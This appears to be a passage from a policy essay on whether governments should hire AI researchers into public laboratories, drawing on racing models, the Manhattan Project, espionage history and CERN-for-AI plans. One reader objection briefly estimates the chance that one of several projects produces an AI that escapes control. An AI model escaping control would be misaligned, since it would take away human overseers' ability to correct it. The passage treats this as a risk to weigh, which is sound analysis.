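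When μ = 2 and e = 1, the probability of disaster with five teams is 60%. If a government founds a laboratory that joins the race as a sixth team, the probability rises to 67%. If the government instead merges three of the five companies, leaving three teams, the probability falls to 33%, and with two teams it falls to zero. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, and the model assumes that carelessness makes a team faster. Under that assumption, founding a competitor and merging competitors have opposite effects, and a plan to "bring researchers into government" could mean either. A public laboratory would avoid this problem only if it stayed out of the race and the companies believed it would.

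Merging teams can, however, slightly increase the risk of disaster when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. At lower values of μ, extra teams increase the danger even when each team knows only its own capability.

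Information about rivals raises the risk of disaster in the model. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everybody knows everything. This gives some support to containment, because researchers who change companies have a good idea of their old employer's progress. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

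Their model doesn't include hiring, but one of its formulas suggests that it matters which team a public laboratory recruits from. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 50%. If the government hires some of the leader's best people and the lead shrinks to 0.4, safety falls to 40%, whereas if it hires from the runner-up and the lead grows to 0.6, safety rises to 60%. A new laboratory would naturally want people from the best company, but recruiting them is most likely to make that company hurry.

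### A single Western project

The most extreme case is to merge every American frontier company into one, or close all but the leader. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but they are very uncertain and say anyone confident about the benefits should be less confident.

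Hadshar and Davidson accept that merging Western companies into one project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other. For example, two groups with rival designs might compete for the next big training run, and each would have a reason to play down its safety problems. The merger would also remove some useful competition. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could control much of the harmful racing without a merger.

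The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain enough of a lead to slow down at a dangerous moment. But pooling might also lead China to pool its own computing power, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A merged project might also be slower, with more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing it would be politically difficult even with a large lead.

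Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so a big American project meant to win that race could help provoke China into it. In effect, they also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effects of not knowing a rival's strength. AI is harder to count than missiles, and two governments that misjudge each other's strength may both think they can win a war. The 2013 model counts only accidents with AI, so its results leave out wars that begin this way.

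One argument for a single project is that it would be more secure, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. Hadshar and Davidson reply that it would also be a more tempting target, and that a government could require strong security at several companies. If three companies with 100 researchers each became a state project with 1,000, more people would also know secrets worth stealing. The number of people with access may matter more for containing know-how than the number of employers.

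One objection from readers of the essay was that every separate project adds another chance of disaster. If each of five projects independently had a 5% chance of producing an AI that escapes control, the chance of at least one escape would be about 23%. The reply was that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe, and a single success could help everyone. But that benefit depends on companies sharing a valuable discovery with their competitors, which the objector doubted.

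Another objection was that attackers look for the weakest target. A thief with a 50% chance of robbing one well-guarded project might have only a 33% chance against each of three companies, but a 70% chance of robbing at least one of them.

Some readers expected a merged project to be much slower, and thought this would be its main benefit. One pointed out that ending the talent race might instead bring AGI sooner, because a single employer could pay researchers less and spend the savings on everything else. The savings would be small next to the cost of computing, but the point is fair, since lowering researchers' pay is a separate goal from slowing research.

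### When AI does more of the research

All of these models treat research as something people do, which is becoming less true. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that its AI system Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. If Claude could keep doing that share by itself, losing a tenth of the people would remove only 7.4% of the research labour, and the delay in the toy calculation would shrink from a month to about three weeks.

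The delay could shrink much further as AI systems take over research. These systems run on computing power, so progress would depend more on computing power (K) and less on human researchers (L). If the exponent on human researchers fell from 0.4 to 0.1, hiring away a tenth of them would delay a 24-month goal by about a week. A public laboratory with plenty of people and few chips would then do little to slow the companies and would get little research done.

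But automation may first make a few people more valuable. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of Anthropic's code by August, yet the company did not believe its research was going twice as fast, so something other than writing code was evidently holding it back. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* identifies one bottleneck, the people who review what Claude has written. It also describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each of those 100 people would be extremely valuable to a rival, and a government that hired ten of them might slow the company considerably.

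How long that lasts depends on whether AI gets good at deciding what to work on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of a researcher's day, but it is a narrower skill than deciding which problem is worth a year of work.

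Governments would have to hire researchers quickly, while they are still this valuable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Even the faster federal hiring routes often take up to six months. If that rate held, AI could handle tasks about three times as long by the time a researcher started work.

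## The Manhattan Project and the weapons laboratories

The United States has once before moved the leading people in a field into a government laboratory. The Manhattan Project, the Army's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, quickly brought many of the world's best nuclear physicists to Los Alamos, New Mexico. General Leslie Groves ran the programme and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory, which opened in spring 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project worked fast but guarded its secrets poorly, and Soviet agents had a description of the bomb before the Army tested it.

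### How Los Alamos hired

In 1942 nine universities and institutes were each doing part of the bomb physics under contract. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, records that by October the organisers had decided the work needed a single site. Oppenheimer first recruited the groups that already worked for him at these universities. Whole teams moved together and brought their equipment, including two particle accelerators from Wisconsin, so research began much sooner than it could have in an empty building.

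Nearly every good physicist was already doing war work. James Conant, who chaired the government committee behind much of that research, helped get people released from it. Senior scientists usually knew somebody at Los Alamos, and many were eager to join. Junior ones were harder to find because security rules stopped the laboratory from sending recruiters to universities. It had to rely on a dean at Brown University and an official of the national register of scientists to look for them.

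The Army first planned to put the scientists in uniform. The physicist Robert Bacher recalled in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* that "we were horrified" when Oppenheimer admitted this to several colleagues in January 1943. They argued that military control would cause friction and damage morale. Groves and Conant agreed to start with civilian staff and convert the laboratory to military control later, but they never did. The University of California employed the staff under a contract with the Army, although the university's officers had no part in technical decisions. Many of the scientists were on leave from other universities and expected to go back.

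The laboratory paid younger scientists according to their degrees and how long ago they had earned them. Others kept their previous salaries, except that professors who had been paid for ten months a year were now paid for twelve. People from industry therefore earned more than professors, and some technicians, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, earned more than young physicists. In June 1943 the laboratory proposed a pay scale that virtually froze salaries above $400 a month, or roughly $90,000 a year in today's money. The Army did not approve it until February 1944, and until then nobody had a regular route to promotion.

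The draft also affected staffing at Los Alamos, where the average scientific or technical employee was under 30. The laboratory had to ask for deferments without telling draft boards what the work was. From February 1944 the War Department refused to defer its contractors' employees if they were under 22. The Army drafted these men and sent them back to Los Alamos as soldiers. By August 1945 about 1,800 soldiers with technical skills worked there on military pay, and those who were married lived there without their wives.

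A government trying to hire AI researchers today would have few of these advantages. In David and Hall's model, a government that hires from a fixed supply of researchers drives up their pay. Los Alamos largely escaped this because federal wage controls covered the whole economy, and the other employers were mostly universities and war projects willing to lend people. AI companies have no duty to release anyone, and their researchers can refuse a government offer without risking the draft. Congress could change some of this in an emergency, but the Manhattan Project began when the country was already at war.

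One part of the record supports Harris and Harris, who expect researchers to put up with a guarded compound because they regard the work as a calling. Hawkins and colleagues write that the scientists' interest in the work largely overcame their dislike of isolation. Isolation deterred technicians and administrators much more, and the laboratory found them the hardest staff to recruit.

Los Alamos also needed far more scientists than first planned. The first estimate was 30, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. By the time the laboratory opened, the plan had grown to about 100, and the working population then doubled roughly every nine months. An article by two sociologists in The Independent puts the eventual staff at several thousand, many doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. The core team of a few hundred AI researchers in Aschenbrenner's plan may be too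 small for the same reason.

### Open discussion behind a fence

Groves usually protected secrets by compartmentalisation, but many of the scientists had seen it slow other war research and strongly opposed it. They and the Army agreed on a compromise in which staff could talk freely inside Los Alamos but had to accept unusually strict limits on contact with outsiders. The remote site made this possible. Oppenheimer, rather than a military officer, was responsible for security policy inside the laboratory.

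The laboratory held a weekly colloquium for everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Anyone who attended regularly would know most of what the laboratory was doing and where it was stuck. Speakers sometimes left out exact figures, but Hawkins and colleagues call this open policy a considerable departure from the usual handling of military secrets.

Staff at Los Alamos could not travel beyond the local area or see outside friends until autumn 1944, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Censors read their mail from December 1943. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse who had come to help run the laboratory, left within weeks and wrote in his resignation letter that he found the concern with security depressing.

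Compartmentalisation still applied between Los Alamos and the other sites, and it caused delays. Los Alamos learned "somewhat by accident" that uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, existed. The estimates it received of when uranium and plutonium would arrive were so vague and contradictory that its governing board said scheduling was impossible. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November 1943.

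Open discussion seems to have helped the laboratory solve its hardest problem. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from reactors would start to react too early in the simplest kind of bomb, which fired one piece of material into another like a gun. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. In April 1943 Seth Neddermeyer had been almost alone in thinking this was the better method. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it in August 1944, and implosion worked eleven months later. The change required nuclear physicists, chemists and explosives experts to solve each other's problems, which separate teams would probably have done more slowly if none of them could see the whole design.

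### What the spies gave away

Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read letters, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, did the most damage. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951), a study for the US Congress, reports that the British vouched for Fuchs and the Americans made no further inquiries.

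Compartmentalisation did not stop Klaus Fuchs from spying for the Soviet Union, because his work gave him access to the compartments that mattered. In New York in 1944 he was one of three Britons who could see everything about gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. From August 1944 to June 1946 he worked on bombs at Los Alamos, where he also heard early ideas for the hydrogen bomb. He confessed in January 1950.

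Theodore Hall was 19 and the laboratory's youngest scientist when he decided to give information to the Soviet Union. He used a different courier from Fuchs. By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done, but it never had enough evidence to charge him. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who worked on moulds for the bomb's explosives, learned far more than his job required. The laboratory's own article *Oscar Seborer* is about another spy, whom historians identified only in 2019.

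None of the three best-known spies seems to have acted mainly for money. Fuchs was a committed communist. Hall said decades later that he had wanted a balance of power, though Wellerstein suspects that the 19-year-old's ego also played a part. The Federation of American Scientists suggested in 1994 that some atomic spies might have hoped to prevent a disaster, or even a Western attack on the Soviet Union, by quickly ending the American monopoly. Good pay would not prevent this kind of leak from a single state AI project, because a researcher who would never sell a secret might give one away to stop one government from controlling the technology.

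The Fuchs case also had consequences for the hydrogen bomb. Four days after Fuchs's written confession, President Truman ordered work on the weapon to continue. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it is unclear how far the case affected that order, but it definitely influenced Truman's next one. The Soviet leadership had left its own scientists' hydrogen bomb proposal untouched since the previous summer. It approved a full programme within a month of Truman's announcement, the historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

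### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design. Holloway says Soviet scientists also learned from the spies' reports about plutonium's tendency to fission by itself, which they could not have measured because they had no plutonium. Most estimates of the time saved by spying are between one and three years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated 18 months or more, and FAS reported estimates of about two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, told its author it was one or two years at most. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's research, says the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence.

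These figures are all estimates. The committee was writing in 1951, when Americans knew little about the Soviet project, and Flerov had reason to stress his colleagues' own work. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can quantify how much the stolen information helped, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust it and repeated the work themselves. Igor Kurchatov, who led them, could not tell most of them where his suggestions came from, so he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

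Raw material was at least as important as espionage. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which Kurchatov believed had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Lower estimates of the time saved by all the espionage are also about a year.

Holloway's account also suggests that knowing a bomb would work mattered more than having early reports about it. In October 1941 the Soviet government received a British study concluding that a bomb was possible. It did nothing with the report, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima. AI companies give rivals the same kind of proof whenever they release a model that can do something new, even if no researcher changes jobs.

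The American government published a good deal itself. The Smyth Report, an official account of the project, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the work at the three main sites and the basic physics of the bomb. Scientists wanted citizens to understand the new weapon, and the Army wanted to limit what its former staff could say. Groves allowed the general methods to be published but withheld the engineering details.

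The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that by-products of fission had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. The Army removed the sentence from the next edition. The Russian translation followed the later edition but included the deleted sentence. Its translators had evidently compared the two editions, so the deletion probably drew attention to the problem.

### The Atomic Energy Act and the Q clearance

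The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on 1 January 1947. The act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing their nuclear material, or using that material for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. This information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified without any official having to decide so, even if a private citizen works it out. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

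People who worked with Restricted Data needed a Q clearance, which the Atomic Energy Commission granted after investigating their character, associations and loyalty. The Department of Energy still uses the Q clearance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred sharing Restricted Data even with Britain, whose scientists had helped design the bomb.

It is uncertain whether the government can enforce the "born secret" rule against private citizens. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the question.

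A similar law for AI would let the government classify companies' training methods. But in 1946 nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb had already worked under Army secrecy. Thousands of people at AI companies now know something about training frontier models, and many are not American citizens. Each would need clearance or special permission to keep using what they know, and those who could not get either would have a strong reason to take their knowledge abroad.

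### Losing staff and rebuilding

Los Alamos lost most of its senior scientists soon after the war. Oppenheimer resigned in October 1945, Enrico Fermi moved to the University of Chicago, and Hans Bethe returned to Cornell. Bethe had been recruiting young Los Alamos colleagues to join him there. The laboratory's staff shrank from more than 3,000 to about 1,000. People had joined to win the war, and after it ended, universities offered them open research and ordinary lives.

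Norris Bradbury agreed to run Los Alamos for six months and stayed for 25 years. He hired younger scientists, improved the housing, and brought Bethe, Fermi and others back as consultants, often in the summer. The University of California also continued to operate the laboratory, although its president had meant the university's secret weapons work to end with the war (Pelfrey 2018). The consultants' visits are a useful precedent for AI because they let the government employ a few exceptional people who would never have taken a permanent job. A similar arrangement would do little to slow a talent race, however, if the consultants spent the rest of the year at AI companies.

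In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because the physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The government already employed all the bomb designers in the country, but it wanted the two laboratories to compete. A single AI project might split in the same way if its leaders wanted faster results.

In the best-known use of a clearance against a leading scientist, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 over his past communist associations, a false story he had told security officers in 1943, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a four-week hearing, a three-member board found that he was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one in June 1954, the day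 before his consulting contract was due to expire. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

Losing his clearance shut Oppenheimer out of new secrets and ended his influence on nuclear policy, but he still knew everything he had already learned. An AI researcher who lost a clearance would be in the same position, except that companies and foreign governments would be eager to hire them. Scientists also learned from the case that their advice on a weapon could later count against them. Many physicists were furious, particularly with Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer. But Los Alamos and Livermore kept recruiting, so the damage to hiring is hard to establish.

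### Does know-how stay where people stay?

Fuchs could hand over drawings and figures, but these did not contain everything the designers knew. Some of their knowledge was tacit, meaning that nobody had put it into words and perhaps nobody could. People learn such knowledge by doing the work, usually alongside someone who already can. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making the weapons. They concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would in an important though limited sense be "uninvented", because a later government would have to redo much of the work even with the old documents.

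If they are right, employing researchers in one place could slow the spread of know-how considerably, because thieves would get the documents without the skill. It would also mean that a government could not leave these researchers idle, because their skill would fade and their successors would never acquire it. A laboratory that stopped training frontier models for safety reasons might lose the ability to check anyone else's models after some years.

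British and Soviet experience fits the argument only loosely. Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led its bomb programme, but the 1946 Act denied it further American help. It took almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test. The Soviet Union, working with stolen documents but none of the Los Alamos staff, took four years from the start of its crash programme to its first test. If experience had been decisive, Britain should have had the advantage. But Stalin spent far more on his programme, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of experienced people.

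Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an American experiment in the 1960s that gives a more direct reason for doubt. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They produced a credible design in about three years. But they never had to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge in weapons work lies in machining, casting and assembling the parts.

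The need for hands-on skill protects AI research less than it protects weapons work. A stolen training program can run on someone else's computers with few changes, while building a bomb from a stolen drawing still takes a skilled machinist. Judgment about which experiment to try, or why a training run is failing, is harder to steal, so retaining researchers would help most in protecting that judgment. But other researchers can often acquire it by running their own experiments, if they have enough computing power.

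### Where AI differs

Producing the physical material for nuclear weapons was a greater obstacle than learning the secrets. Wellerstein says it was most of the work. Holloway says that more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project by 1951, but only about 100,000 of them were in its laboratories and production plants. Most of the others mined uranium or worked in construction. A spy's information was useless without this work. The need for advanced chips limits AI development in a similar way, but several companies already have large numbers of them.

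Governments may also overestimate how long they can control a scarce material. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. Once other countries began searching seriously, they found uranium in many more places.

The bomb also had a single customer, the government, which set the deadline, paid for the work and decided when it was finished. AI companies sell their models to businesses and the public, so a state project that took their researchers would have to serve those customers, compete for them, or shut down the market.

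Finally, the scientists who left Los Alamos had no private competitor to join. The 1946 Act made it illegal for a company to own plutonium or enriched uranium or to build a bomb, so they went mainly to universities, where their knowledge of weapons had no commercial use. A researcher who left a government AI laboratory today could return to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and immediately use what they had learned there. To rule out private competitors as the 1946 Act did, a government would have to forbid companies to train frontier models, as MAGIC proposes.

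## CERN and the plans for a CERN for AI

CERN's founders gave it rules almost opposite to those of Los Alamos. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Supporters of a public AI laboratory often name CERN as their model. Some also want the laboratory to keep dangerous methods from spreading, but if it copied CERN's rules, it would deliberately spread know-how widely.

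### How CERN spreads what it learns

The convention lists the exchange of scientists and the training of researchers among CERN's purposes. Member states must help people and technical information to move between countries, but they don't have to share information if they think this would harm their security. CERN itself has to release whatever it discovers. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, so a member state could not lawfully order one of its citizens there to hold back a result.

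Most researchers at CERN are employed by other institutions. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) lists 2,575 full-time-equivalent staff and 12,639 users, most of whom belong to universities and other institutes. About 35% of the staff are on limited-duration contracts, so there are seven or eight users for every permanent employee. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues write in *CERN for AI* that CERN employs some 70% of the world's leading particle physicists, which is very unlikely unless they are counting the users. CERN is a poor precedent for taking researchers out of the job market, because it has gathered much of a field around one set of machines while universities still pay most of the researchers.

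CERN's own staff also come and go. An administrative post it advertised in 2026 came with a five-year contract, after which the holder could apply for a permanent one. In early 2026, CERN's alumni network ran two events for people thinking of leaving, which CERN says often means moving into industry.

Recruitment is easy by comparison. In 2025 CERN published 213 vacancies and had 21,255 applicants, or about 100 for each post. An AI laboratory should not expect as many applicants for each post, because some particle physics is possible only at CERN, according to *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026). A physicist who wants data from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, has to work with CERN, but an AI researcher who wants a very large computer can choose between several companies.

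### What people and suppliers take away

In a survey of past and current CERN users, 63% of those who had left high-energy physics were working in the private sector, often in information technology or finance. CERN Courier's *Assessing CERN's impact on careers* (2019) reports that 70% of the leavers left mainly because the path to a permanent job was long and uncertain. Only 20 to 30% of the people approached replied, so these percentages may be inaccurate for CERN users as a whole. Still, a shortage of permanent posts seems to send many trained people into companies.

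Suppliers also seem to learn from CERN. CERN (2026) reports that firms that won their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 had 15% more patents within five years than similar firms with no CERN connection. Their turnover rose by 14% and their workforce by 13%. CERN may have picked firms that were about to do well anyway, but firms could also plausibly learn from building equipment that nobody has built before. The suppliers of a public AI laboratory would include chipmakers and cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves.

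Rosemberg and colleagues counted 160,860 papers, reports, theses and other outputs from CERN's research between 1989 and 2024, involving 4,654 institutions in 128 countries. They traced citations for about a third of these outputs and found 372,547 later publications that cited at least one of them. CERN signed 89 knowledge-transfer contracts in 2025, most often with companies.

Governments can be relaxed about physicists taking home what they learn about the Large Hadron Collider, because they will have no 27-kilometre accelerator there to use it on. But a researcher who left a public AI laboratory knowing how to train a frontier model could use that knowledge at any company with enough chips.

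### From Gary Marcus to Ursula von der Leyen

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in *The New York Times* in 2017. He thought that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and that companies had little reason to work on them. He wanted its results to be a public good. Chatham House, the British policy institute, names him among those who think such a body could take safety research further than one firm or country could.

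European researchers were more worried about losing colleagues. In a 2018 open letter, a group of them proposed the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), partly to keep the best people from leaving for American companies. They modeled it on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has sites in several countries.

A rival group, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE), wanted a central hub as well as a network. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for 'Cern of AI'* (2020) describes a site that would host up to 800 researchers but employ only support staff. Leading academics would receive large grants and in return spend part of their time there, without moving from their home countries. Of all the AI proposals, this one works most like CERN. The plan would hardly affect the companies'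 hiring, and each visitor would take home what they had learned.

In 2024 the EU's chief scientific advisers recommended a publicly funded "distributed institute" to help scientists in every field use AI. That July, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council to pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* criticised earlier proposals for dealing too narrowly with AI in science and academia, and called for an institute that could build world-leading models.

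CERN was partly an attempt to stop scientists leaving for America after the war. Juijn and colleagues report that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13% leave for the United States. A laboratory that persuaded more of them to stay would shrink the pool from which American companies recruit. That might slow the companies a little, but in David and Hall's model it would also lead them to offer other researchers more.

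### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

Reddel and Pataki work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that has written the most detailed plan for a European laboratory. Its first report, published by Juijn and colleagues in 2024, set out a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. The specific estimate is €31.5 billion, calculated as follows.

| Item | Cost over three years |
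|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

The staff budget would pay for 3,000 people at an average cost of €500,000 a year, and the laboratory would spend six times as much on everything else. Juijn and colleagues see the computing as part of the recruitment offer because they believe many academics joined companies to test their ideas on a larger scale.

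The Centre meant this budget to make Europe competitive by 2026, but the companies' spending soon exceeded it. The second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that OpenAI and its partners had just announced a $100 billion investment in American data centres. It argues that the richest developer would not necessarily win, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had done well with far less money.

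The Centre's hiring plan relies on famous scientists and flexible rules. Reddel and Pataki point to Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, whose appointments at the British and American AI safety institutes helped attract other researchers. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU partnership that can take private money and set its own employment terms. They warn that EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, chose restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements when it didn't have to. The EU's auditors found that EuroHPC recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and the difficulty of finding rare specialists, so looser rules might have solved only part of the problem.

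The laboratory would have two tiers of security, based on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Most work would be in the lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, which can stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. Sensitive work would be in the upper tier, at levels 3 and 4. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Upper-tier staff would face occasional integrity tests and a programme to detect insider threats. The laboratory's own teams would nearly always do the upper-tier research, while many lower-tier programmes would pay universities and companies to do it.

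Full members could vote and have access to upper-tier models, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work. The founders would be EU countries and close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues would allow the laboratory to suspend or expel a member that passed on technology without permission. This would give governments a reason to be careful, but it would do little about a researcher who resigned and joined a company.

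They nevertheless treat openness as normal in their plan. They count it as a benefit that scientists and engineers would take techniques back to their home institutions. They also say that hiding information without a clear security reason should be a red flag that could end a programme. Companies could contribute staff to some programmes in return for a share of the intellectual property, and those staff would presumably take what they learned back to their employers.

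The plan could intensify the race for talent, because it would put a well-funded new employer into the market and ask its chief scientist to persuade people to leave industry for Europe. Juijn and colleagues advise against trying to beat the American companies by using the same methods. They would rather back between three and ten neglected approaches, such as AI systems that researchers can mathematically prove are safe. If the laboratory kept to these, it would compete for fewer of the companies' key people. But the plan also includes large general-purpose models, which would require people who have trained such models before.

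### What the EU has built so far

By late 2026 the EU had paid for computing centres, networks and grants, but it had no central laboratory like the one the Centre proposed. The Commission's nearest equivalent, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), began as a pilot in November 2025. It is a "virtual" institute, so the researchers it supports keep their existing employers. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (Sipos, Andreozzi and colleagues, 2026) describes its founding project, in which scientific organisations advise the Commission on how RAISE should grow. The project runs until May 2028, so the larger questions about RAISE's design may stay open for some time.

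The EU's "AI factories" are centres built around EuroHPC's supercomputers, where start-ups and researchers can get computing time and technical help. Petropoulos and colleagues consider them useful but too small and scattered for frontier AI, and say they lack a targeted research strategy. In April 2025 the Commission set out plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five full gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips, more than the 400,000 the Centre asked for, counting two AI chips in each superchip in its plan. But they would be public-private facilities serving many customers, and researchers could use them without leaving their companies.

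In October 2025, the Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring European companies and researchers together on advanced models. Like the other programmes, it supports people who work elsewhere, so the EU itself probably employs almost no researchers to build frontier models.

European scientists can use very large models without such a laboratory. The EGI Foundation, where Sipos and colleagues work, coordinates shared computing for more than 160,000 researchers. Its new language-model service runs six models from Europe, the United States and China on computers in the Czech Republic and Hungary. One of them is Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer has released its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. European laboratories gained this capability without anyone who built the model changing jobs, and a public employer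 could not have prevented that by hiring European researchers.

### One hub or many laboratories

Holger Hoos, one of CLAIRE's founders, argued for a hub on the grounds of "critical mass". He told Times Higher Education that rivalling companies such as Google sometimes depends on gathering the right people in one place. Juijn and colleagues also argue for a hub, because experts are scarce. They report that more than half of the top AI talent is in the United States and Britain, and that if Europe spread its few experts over many sites, no site would have a competitive team. They also give a technical reason to put the computers, though not necessarily the people, in one place. The chips constantly exchange data during a large training run, and long distances between them waste much of their power.

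Juijn and colleagues also give examples of governments sharing out the money. In one programme, 16 member states were trying to build models in their own languages with a total budget of under €100 million. Larger multilingual models have repeatedly outperformed such specialised ones.

One argument for a network is that AI work is so varied. Daniela Diaconu, who coordinated ELLIS, said that people used the label "AI" for so many different needs that a single organisation could not meet them all. A network lets researchers stay near their families, students and local companies. It also avoids a dispute over where to put a single hub, which countries that lost the bid might see as a threat to their own research. As a compromise, Petropoulos and colleagues propose a central facility for sensitive work and partner laboratories across Europe for the rest.

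A hub would contain know-how better than a network only if people stayed there. One guarded site is easier to protect than twenty, but if placements were short, researchers from all over Europe would learn the same methods at the hub and take them home, which could spread know-how faster than a network would.

### Open, graded and closed laboratories

Five rules largely determine how fast know-how leaves a laboratory. The table compares these rules at CERN, in the Centre's plan, and in a closed laboratory like MAGIC. CERN has no frontier models, so its entry for model weights is inferred from its publication rule.

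| Rule | Open, like CERN | Graded, as the Centre plans | Closed, like MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | All results | Most results, except in sensitive programmes | Little, and only after checks |
| Length of contract | Often five years, plus many visitors | Programmes last five to seven years | Long careers would suit it best |
| Nationality | Wide access through universities | Sensitive work only for trusted members | Very few people from any country |
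| Access to model weights | Free to everyone | Free at first, with limits as models become more dangerous | Kept inside |
| Joining a company afterwards | Allowed, with help from the alumni network | Apparently allowed | Barred for years |

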